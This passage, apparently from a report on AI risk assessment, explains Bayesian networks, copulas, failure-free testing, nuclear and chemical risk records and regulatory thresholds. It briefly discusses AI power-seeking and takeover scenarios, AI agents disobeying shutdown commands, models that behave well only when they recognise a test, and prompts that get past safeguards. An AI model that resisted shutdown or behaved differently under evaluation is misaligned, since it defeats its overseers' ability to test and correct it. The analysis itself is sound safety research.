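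### Putting the link into a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network makes dependencies between variables explicit. The analyst draws a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it influences. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it.

In the example above, one node stands for the system's ability, with arrows to three nodes for the steps. The steps need no arrows between them, because once the analyst knows that the system is strong, success at one step gives no further information about the others. The probability of any full combination is:

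P(ability) × P(step 1 | ability) × P(step 2 | ability) × P(step 3 | ability)

The analyst can then add evidence. Suppose strong systems pass a certain test 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent. If this system passes, the chance that it is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.365 to 0.58. If it fails, the chance of completing the attack falls to 0.15. One result changes the estimates for all three steps, which wouldn't happen if the analyst had entered three unrelated numbers.

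### A network for cyber risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using these networks to judge when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. It criticises developers' current thresholds for their yes-or-no cut-offs and vague wording. A few, however, include a measurable criterion, such as the AI company Magic's, which is a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws.

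The white paper's sample threshold is also vague. AI would cross it by changing attackers' methods so much that defenders could no longer keep up, or by changing the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. The proposed improvement splits this statement into measurable variables, such as the quality of AI-written malware, the availability of offensive AI tools and the effectiveness of phishing filters. Each variable has a few possible states. The network's final node might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, with a probability for each.

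Those probabilities would come from test results, incident records and expert opinion. The analyst can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary dataset, whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert thinks a filter misses 30 percent of phishing emails, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 emails. The opinion then counts as 6 misses in 20 emails. If a real test finds 40 misses in 80 emails, the combined estimate is 46 misses in 100, or 46 percent. The opinion affects the estimate less as real data accumulate.

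The white paper's worked example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to get information or access. It considers how AI could make messages more convincing, choose targets better, automate campaigns and increase their volume, and looks for evidence about defences against each. In one experiment it cites, 54 percent of recipients clicked links in fully automated AI emails, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails with no false alarms. The paper's illustrative network links variables such as AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering to whether an employee opens a malicious email.

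It would be tempting to multiply the 2.75 percent of emails that the detector missed by the 54 percent click rate. But the emails that fool a filter may also be the ones most likely to fool a person. These invented figures show how much that could matter:

| Type of email | Share of emails | Filter misses it | Employee opens it if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
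| Crude | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

On average the filter misses 21 percent of emails, and employees would open 30 percent if all of them arrived. Multiplying these averages gives a 6.3 percent chance that an email gets past the filter and is opened. A network with a node for the type of email gives 10.1 percent. If AI raised the share of polished emails to 90 percent, that figure would rise to 18 percent.

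An analyst can also reason backwards and infer that, if an employee has opened a malicious email, there is a 99 percent chance that it was a polished one. The analyst can then change one input at a time to see which defence matters most. A filter that caught every crude email would reduce the 10.1 percent only to 10 percent, while one that halved the number of polished emails that get through would reduce it to 5.1 percent.

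### What the network leaves out

The white paper prefers Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs established historical data. However, simulations can also run on expert estimates, as SaferAI's do, which weakens this reason. A network is more useful for showing which events depend on each other and for updating every linked estimate when new evidence arrives.

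The white paper acknowledges that modellers often reduce each node to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. It also warns that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. Without a standard method for turning test results into probabilities, two teams could draw the same network but fill in its tables with very different numbers.

Jackson and colleagues, some of whom wrote the white paper, describe two structural limits. One is that a node's probability table grows exponentially with the number of variables that point to it. If five variables with four states each point to a node, its table must cover 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a sixth would raise that to 4,096. No panel of experts could estimate so many probabilities carefully. Modellers can instead use a formula that treats each cause as acting separately, but this partly restores the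 assumption of independence they were trying to avoid.

The other limit is that the network can't contain loops, such as those between attack and defence. A modeller can get around this by copying the network for each month and drawing arrows from one month to the next, but then has to estimate many more probabilities.

Even a modest model has many possible links between its inputs. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45, and that a quantity added to describe a link may be so uncertain that including it defeats the purpose. This is a good argument for modelling only the few shared causes that could change a decision, such as the AI system's overall ability.

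### One network or separate scenarios

SaferAI models each kind of attack separately, whereas the Berkeley network would estimate the probability that AI-enabled attacks as a whole have crossed a threshold. The network could include variables that affect many attacks at once.

Whether separate models are good enough depends partly on what a regulator wants to limit. Suppose each of two kinds of attack has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage next year. The expected total is $200 million whether or not the attacks are linked, because expected values always add. But the chance of losing $2 billion is 1 percent if the attacks are independent and 10 percent if the same advance in AI would cause both. A regulator therefore needs to model the links between scenarios to limit very large losses, but not to limit expected damage.

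Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop increasingly agreed that the field will need several models, since one built to test a threshold may be poor at ranking defences. They also saw agreement between different models as a reason for more confidence, but this holds only to the extent that the models have separate inputs. If both models get their inputs from the same nine experts and two benchmarks, agreement between them adds little.

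### When nobody knows how strong the links are

An analyst who expects inputs to be linked, but can't draw the causes, can use a copula. This is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. For two quantities *x* and *y*, with distributions F and G:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F(x) and G(y) are the percentiles of *x* and *y* in their own distributions, and the copula C describes how those percentiles move together. C multiplies the percentiles if *x* and *y* are independent, and takes the smaller one if they always rise and fall together. For example, in a simulation of attacks on manufacturers, a copula could make high draws for the number of criminal groups tend to occur with high draws for attempts per group, without changing the estimate for either.

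The analyst still has to choose the copula, and the choice matters most for extreme outcomes. Under the common Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, two quantities are both in their top 1 percent about 13 times as often as they would be if they were independent. The Student's *t* copula, another standard choice, can roughly double that frequency at the same correlation. Analysts can rarely tell from ordinary data which copula is right, because the data contain few joint extremes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used the Gaussian copula to price bundles of mortgages, and many more borrowers defaulted together than the banks' models had predicted.

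Probability bounds analysis avoids this choice. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest results that are consistent with what is known. If nothing is known about the links between events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and we don't know how their failures are linked, the chance that all three fail is anywhere between 0 and 1 in 100. The chance that at least one fails is between 1 and 3 in 100, so it is known to within a factor of three. Assessors who don't know how events are linked can therefore add the probabilities of rare alternative scenarios fairly safely, but they can't safely multiply the failure rates of safeguards.

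The method also works when the inputs are uncertain. Analysts represent an uncertain quantity by a pair of curves, called a probability box, with the true distribution somewhere between them. The resulting bounds can be too wide to be useful, but they don't depend on assumptions that nobody can defend. A standard could make the upper bound the default and accept a lower figure only with evidence of independence. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 requests, a developer claiming that all three fail together only once in a million would then have to justify using that figure instead of the upper bound of 1 in 100.

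### Carlsmith's six premises

Dependence is particularly important in long chains of reasoning about events without precedent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe would drastically reduce how good humanity's long-term future could be. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the previous ones were true:

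| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best people at tasks such as research or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
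| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and called it highly unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

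### Whether long chains bias the answer

The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, partly because they hesitate to give any stage a very high probability. If each of six stages should get 95 percent, the combined probability is 74 percent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80 percent arrives at 26 percent. With twelve stages, the combined probabilities are 54 and 7 percent.

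*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's first concern, that forecasters don't really imagine the earlier stages having happened. The Alignment Forum entry *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and estimated his overall chance at 2 percent. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

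The strong and weak AI systems from earlier help explain the gap. If a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, with the same 0.9 and 0.1 chances of passing each stage, the average chance per stage is also 50 percent. But the chance of passing all six is 27 percent rather than 2 percent, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two is 81 percent. This doesn't prove that Silver's original 2 percent was too low, since few people expected Trump to win. His clearer mistake was leaving the later stages at 50 percent after assuming success in the earlier ones.

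Carlsmith's estimate could have the same problem. Suppose he had been torn between a pessimistic view, with probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 percent for the third, fourth and fifth premises, and an optimistic view, with 10, 40 and 10 percent. The averages are the 40, 65 and 40 percent that he used, but calculating the total under each view and then averaging the two totals gives 11 percent instead of 5. If his figures already accounted for what he would learn from the earlier premises being true, no correction is needed. Only Carlsmith could say how well he did this, and he listed the difficulty as a possible source of bias.

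His main reply is that shorter arguments can hide necessary conditions. Some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and a forecaster who estimates the total directly may forget some of them. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. This is weak evidence against bias, since he deliberately kept the versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

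A better test is to compare Carlsmith's estimate with that of Soares (2021), who disagreed with him. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent. Both totals come from three-step chains, so the number of stages can't explain the difference. On a log scale, more than half of the gap comes from the last premise, that misaligned systems in use would disempower humanity. Even if neither total is reliable, the chain is useful here because it shows where the two disagree.

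Nate Soares also objected that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, somebody might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which all six conditions must hold, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith accepted that his figure was a lower bound in this respect, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for other scenarios involving power-seeking AI.

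Listing many routes to disaster can make the total risk look too high if the routes are treated as independent. Five independent routes with a 20 percent chance each would give a 67 percent chance of at least one disaster. But if all five depend on the same technical breakthrough, which has a 25 percent chance of happening, the total can't exceed 25 percent. The routes to an AI catastrophe probably share conditions, such as someone building sufficiently capable systems.

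A single chain can show that a system exceeds a risk limit if its probabilities are sound. To show that the system is within the limit, the analyst would also need an upper bound on the risk from the routes the chain leaves out.

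## How estimates can be checked when the worst outcomes have not happened

Insurers can check a model of flood losses against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be checked this way because the catastrophes they cover haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Analysts can still test a system many times, ask several teams to assess it separately, or compare parts of a risk model with evidence.

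### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability were *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure probability is about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. A thousand tests without a failure therefore show only that the probability is probably below 3 in 1,000. By the same formula, showing that aviation software fails less than once per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Even with 10,000 machines running at once, that would take 34 years.

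*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers flight software that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy running continuously would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. Some hoped to avoid this wait by extrapolating from how much the software improves as engineers fix the errors found in testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. But the remaining errors appear more and more rarely. If the trend continued, finding the last error that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

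Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it. An observer with no initial opinion who has seen *t₀* hours without a failure should believe that the system will survive another *t* hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure justify even odds that the system will run for another thousand without one, so even odds on a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Anyone who claims more after a short test must be relying on a belief they already held for other reasons.

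A good development record is one such reason, but a weak one. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the same kind of observer should put the chance that the eleventh is reliable at 11 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a clean test raises confidence only modestly. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A standard for AI could similarly cap the reliability that a developer may claim for a filter.

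### What changes for AI systems

Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once and create test situations that rarely arise in use. Butler and Finelli made an exception for cases like this. If software receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the 1.14 million years of testing would take only 16 days. A developer could similarly give an AI agent 3 million simulated shutdown commands. If the agent obeyed them all, its failure probability would be below about one in a million per command, or one in 100,000 a year if it received ten real commands a year.

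The arithmetic is much less favourable for a system in constant use. If an assistant passes a million tests, up to 3 in a million of its answers could still be dangerous. If it then answers a billion questions a day, that would be up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. In AI testing, another AI model often makes that decision. If that model never detects a certain kind of dangerous answer, a million clean results give no evidence of how often the tested system produces such answers.

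The 3/n formula also relies on three assumptions that are doubtful for AI: that the system stays the same, that the tests resemble real use, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Developers often update their models. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a system. Strictly, the count of tests without a failure restarts after every update. Some of the earlier evidence presumably still applies, but nobody has a rule for how much.

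Attackers search for prompts that get past the safeguards rather than choosing prompts at random. If one prompt in ten million gets through, a million random tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but an attacker needs to find it only once.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose it passes 10,000 tests but recognises 99 percent of them. The remaining 100 give an upper limit on its failure rate of about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, rather than the 0.03 percent that all 10,000 would give. Assessors can't reliably make this correction because they don't know how many tests the model recognised. Adding tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, but making the tests more realistic would.

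### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Even when nobody can observe the true frequency of an accident, researchers can check whether different analysts arrive at the same estimate. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results. Six teams estimated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident.

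At first, the highest and lowest frequencies for the same accident differed by a factor of up to 25,000. Some of this came from different readings of the task. For one pipe, a team counted 10 metres and another counted 1,000. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, the operating hours and the number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. These are four of the eleven accidents:

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With common assumptions |
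|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe near a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The loading arm breaks or comes loose from a truck | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Using common assumptions removed most of the teams' disagreement about pipes. It increased their disagreement about the truck's tank, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. The highest final estimate was at most 100 times the lowest for seven of the eleven accidents, and between about 250 and 14,000 times the lowest for the other four.

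Splitting a scenario into steps will improve AI risk modellers' estimates only if they know something about the steps. In the loading arm case, one team split the accident into four causes but could find data for only one of them. Its guesses about the other three dominated its estimate, which was at least 350 times as high as any other team's.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. One team estimated that gas from a ruptured pressurised tank could still kill 1 percent of people 570 metres away, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. A town planner would draw very different safety zones depending on which estimate they used.

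The teams agreed more closely on rankings. All six that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The team that counted failures ranked it among the most likely because its method ignored how strong each safeguard was.

Researchers disagree about what the exercise implies for risk assessment in general. Lauridsen and colleagues blame part of the initial disagreement on the exercise itself, because the teams visited the plant only once and some of the accident definitions were ambiguous. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) reject the claim that quantitative risk assessment in general is accurate enough to compare with a target, although they believe that, done well, it probably helps people design safer systems. They add that repeatability studies can refute a claim of accuracy but can't confirm it,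 because teams that agree may all be wrong.

Both readings fit the results. Fixed definitions helped a lot where the teams had similar data on failures, but much less where they had to guess, as AI risk modellers usually do. Modellers should also be wary of the error ranges that a single team reports. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's own range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

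Quantitative risk analysis is widely used, but Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers found in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* that academics had paid much less attention to whether the method is valid than its importance would justify. Terje Aven examined its scientific basis in *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) and concluded that the method does not in general meet the criteria of reliability and validity.

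### Reactor core damage, predicted and observed

A single plant doesn't run long enough to test its own PRA, but the world's commercial reactors together have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five large reactors have melted down in that time: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 if the three at Fukushima count as one.

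Many modern PRAs estimate the frequency of core damage at about 1 in 100,000 a year or lower. If that were the true worldwide average, the expected number of accidents so far would be 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. With WASH-1400's older figure of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance would be 8 percent. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with the lower estimate as a world average but fits the higher one.

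Critics of nuclear power can make the comparison look worse by adding partial meltdowns at early and experimental reactors. Defenders can leave out Chernobyl, whose design Western countries didn't use for power, and argue that owners have improved their plants after each accident. They can also note that many PRAs covered only failures that began inside the plant, which excluded Fukushima's tsunami. This explains the mismatch, but it also means that the published figure did not include all of the risk.

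Data from a single country give an even less precise estimate. American reactors have had one such meltdown in somewhat under 5,000 reactor-years. Even after more than half a century of operation with designs that changed slowly, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which includes almost every figure that either side has proposed.

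### Learning from near misses

A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident but didn't. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misled by their instruments cut off emergency cooling, but they recognised the problem in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted the core at Three Mile Island.

The NRC has studied precursors systematically since then, as the Lewis review had recommended. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Adding these probabilities over many incidents and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimate of core damage frequency based on real events. The first such study, in 1982, estimated a few core damage events per 1,000 reactor-years for the 1970s, tens of times WASH-1400's figure. The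 industry disputed the new estimate as far too pessimistic. Precursors add evidence, but analysts still have to estimate how close each one came to core damage.

For AI, precursors could show that a risk model is wrong long before a catastrophe. In the first section's example, the company's risk model implies that a hidden instruction will get past the filter only once in 200 years. If this happened twice in the first year, the company would know that the model was wrong, even though the reviewers had saved the database. A year with no recorded near misses would prove little, especially if nobody was looking for them. Jackson and colleagues report that records of AI near misses are poor. Participants in their workshop suggested that a neutral body collect reports, as NASA does for aviation.

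### Checking parts of an AI risk model

Cyberattacks cause losses every year, so modellers can use them for back-testing, which means comparing a model's results with past outcomes. The comparison tests the model only if the modellers haven't used the same data to set its inputs. For example, they could use data up to the end of one year to estimate ransomware losses for the next, then compare the estimate with the actual losses.

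Even then, a wide range is hard to refute. SaferAI's 90 percent range for losses from ransomware against small companies, from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, would fit almost any outcome. Testing all nine of its models together would be more informative. If the ranges are well calibrated, about eight of the nine should contain the true figure. If the errors are also unrelated, the chance that five or fewer would contain it is less than 1 percent. But SaferAI assumed that attackers face no working safeguards, so lower actual losses wouldn't necessarily refute the models.

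Poor data also make estimates hard to check. Jackson and colleagues note that figures for the damage from the same kinds of incident vary widely between sources, and that incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. Even if a method predicted common attacks well, that would be little evidence that it could estimate the risk of an attack that happens once a century.

Controlled trials can check the estimate for a single step. Jackson and colleagues suggest, for example, having novice hackers attempt a task with AI and comparing the result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. Detecting small effects requires large trials. In the earlier example of attacks on manufacturers, AI raised the chance of halting production from 10 to 15 percent. A trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, whereas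 Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 people in total. A trial of one step also can't test whether the modellers have connected the steps correctly.

Chemical engineers have an advantage in checking estimates because they can release gas in the open and measure where it goes. Slides from Britain's safety regulator, HSE (2022), show that predictions of gas concentrations from many groups' computer models varied by a factor of between 10 and 100. Some predictions matched the measurements well, but nobody could have told which ones without the measurements.

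Some checks need no outside data. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. In the manufacturers example, the average damage was $63 million a year. Raising only the damage per attack to the top of its range, $11 million, raises that average to $173 million. If the limit were $100 million, this input would determine whether the estimate was within it, so better data on the input would be worth collecting. When the result hardly changes, an error in the input matters less. But the method can't reveal an input that the model omits, and changing one input at a time misses errors that several inputs share.

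Jackson and colleagues also propose checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. They suggest measuring importance with Shapley values, which divide a total among the factors that jointly produce it. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, not that it is correct, but it can still be enough for some decisions. If two models disagree about the total damage but both find that training staff prevents more of it than buying a new filter, a company can reasonably start with the training. In ASSURANCE, teams that disagreed greatly about frequencies mostly agreed on the ranking, which supports using estimates this way. However, a ranking can't show whether a system meets a limit.

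Disagreement between independently built models shows which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters combine several models, weight each one by how well it has predicted the weather, and can update the weights every day. Someone assessing AI risk could also average several models of a catastrophe, but would have no outcomes to base the weights on.

### Scenarios nobody listed

None of these checks measures the risk from scenarios the model leaves out. Even if the estimates for the listed scenarios are about right, their total is a lower bound on the risk, as with Carlsmith's chain. It can therefore show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it meets one. Pessimistic estimates for the listed scenarios might make up for the missing ones, but the assessor cannot know whether they do.

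Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks, and there are no past cases of loss of control.

The historical record gives an upper bound on risk that includes scenarios an assessment did not list, but the bound is too high to be useful. AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT came out. If the risk was the same and independent each year, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is 53 percent a year. Applying that limit today also assumes that current systems are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

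A method that ecologists use to count animals can roughly estimate how many scenarios a risk assessment has missed. Suppose two teams list scenarios separately. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found half of all scenarios, which would make 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 would be missing. This estimate is too low if both teams read the same papers and overlook the same things, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the missing scenarios are.

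Assessors can sometimes avoid listing every scenario. If every way a model could cause a certain harm requires one ability, and good tests show that the model lacks it, the result also covers scenarios nobody has thought of. Nuclear engineers get a similar benefit from a containment building, which holds back radioactivity whatever caused the meltdown. The argument fails if the model can cause the harm without that ability, and this is harder to rule out than a way for radioactivity to get past a concrete wall. The argument also stops applying once a model acquires the ability.

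### Khlaaf's criticism and the case for explicit numbers

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, made a more basic objection in a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, arguing that AI developers had borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. Safety depends on a whole system in a particular setting, so an assessor has to define where and how people will use the system before estimating its risk. For a self-driving car, the definition might be dry motorways in daylight. Developers of general-purpose models rarely provide such a definition. In a 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies and safety organisations were also replacing established methods with ill-defined alternatives, and letting speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race influence how much danger they would tolerate.

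The objection about defined use is hard to answer for general-purpose models. A series of tests without failures is evidence about real use only if the tests resemble it, and nobody can sample from an undefined set of uses. An assessor could define the uses of the wholesaler's payment agent quite precisely, but not those of the model it runs on. The objection is weaker against SaferAI's cyber risk models, which specify an attacker, a target and a method, but these cover only a small part of what people do with general-purpose models.

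Murray and colleagues defend publishing figures that they don't yet consider fit for decisions. They argue that figures let experts identify exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which qualitative assessments alone don't allow. In the wholesaler example, which produced estimates of 0.0006 and 0.54 frauds a year, a critic who sees the first calculation can challenge its assumption that the list check catches 99 percent of forged accounts. A rating of "low" would not reveal that assumption. Similarly, the Lewis review could criticize WASH-1400's error bars because the study had stated them.

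Some engineers wanted to stop assigning probabilities to software failures because they thought it invited self-deception. In a related argument in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini replied that people who disagree about uncertainty need probabilities to argue about it. If a calculation shows that there is little reason for confidence in a system before anyone uses it, they considered that a benefit of the method.

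This defence works only if people correct the numbers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that people could see which estimates to revise when a new kind of attack or a more capable model appeared. That would help, but somebody also has to check the estimates. Rae and colleagues found that engineers had used fault trees for about half a century but had done little to test the resulting estimates, and that the few empirical studies seemed not to have changed how people worked.

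## How much risk a standard would allow

A risk estimate can lead to a decision only after someone has set how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites have set such limits for decades. Their methods carry over to AI fairly well, but their numbers vary so much that an AI standard can't simply copy them.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* distinguishes two measures of danger to life. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies from an activity in a given year. Limiting individual risk prevents a few people from bearing most of the danger. Societal risk is the probability of accidents that kill many people at once.

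Total harm can grow with the number of people exposed, even if each person's risk stays the same. Suppose each car of a certain model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 cars on the road, that means one death a century, and with 10 million it means 100 deaths a year. An AI company can gain users much faster than a carmaker can sell cars, so a limit on individual risk alone would not stop total harm from rising quickly.

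Regulators plot societal risk on a frequency-number (F-N) curve, which is a risk curve for deaths. For every number N, it gives the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit is a line that the curve should stay below:

frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

C is the allowed frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α sets how fast the allowed frequency falls as accidents get larger. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if α is 1, and a hundred times as rare if α is 2. TU Delft calls the steeper line risk averse because it treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

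### The British bands and the Dutch line

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which the British safety regulator published in 2001, divides individual risk into three regions:

| Yearly risk of death for one person | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop, except in rare cases |
| From there down to 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
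| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually no further action |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper ones rarely matter. Even in farming and forestry, about 1 in 13,000 workers died in the year to 2000. For societal risk, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took that figure from Canvey Island, a cluster of plants on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warned that the figure might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

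The Dutch line for industrial sites had a C of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 2, so it allowed an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more once in 10 million. For accidents with 50 or more deaths, the Dutch figure is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British one. But the British figure marks the edge of what is intolerable, while the Dutch line was a guide value. It had no hard legal force and municipalities had some freedom in applying it, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety.

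The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) thought European practice had converged on the Dutch values, with an individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a wider survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

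The Dutch stopped prescribing the F-N curve on 1 January 2024, when new rules in the government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024) took effect. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) describes the replacement, a set of "attention areas" around each site in which a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people indoors. Their boundaries depend on how far the heat, blast or gas would reach, not on how often an accident would happen. Authorities must still consider the yearly chance of ten or more deaths, but they need not calculate a curve. The individual risk limit of 1 in a million still applies.

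### Reducing risk further than the limit requires

In the tolerable region, a British operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a new valve would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for such calculations, so the benefit is £200,000. The operator must install the valve if it costs £150,000, and probably also if it costs £300,000, because the test is designed to favour safety. The operator could refuse if it costs £5 million. Critics of ALARP complain that nobody knows where between these amounts the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

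HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that if a safeguard moves risk to other people, the operator should subtract that risk from the benefit. This would matter for AI because if one developer's model refuses to write fraudulent emails and the fraudsters switch to a competitor's, the refusal prevents less harm than the developer would estimate from its own records.

ALARP would give AI developers a reason to keep reducing risk after meeting a limit. But it would still rely on unreliable estimates, because the figure of 0.2 deaths in the example also has to come from a risk model.

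### Numbers proposed for AI

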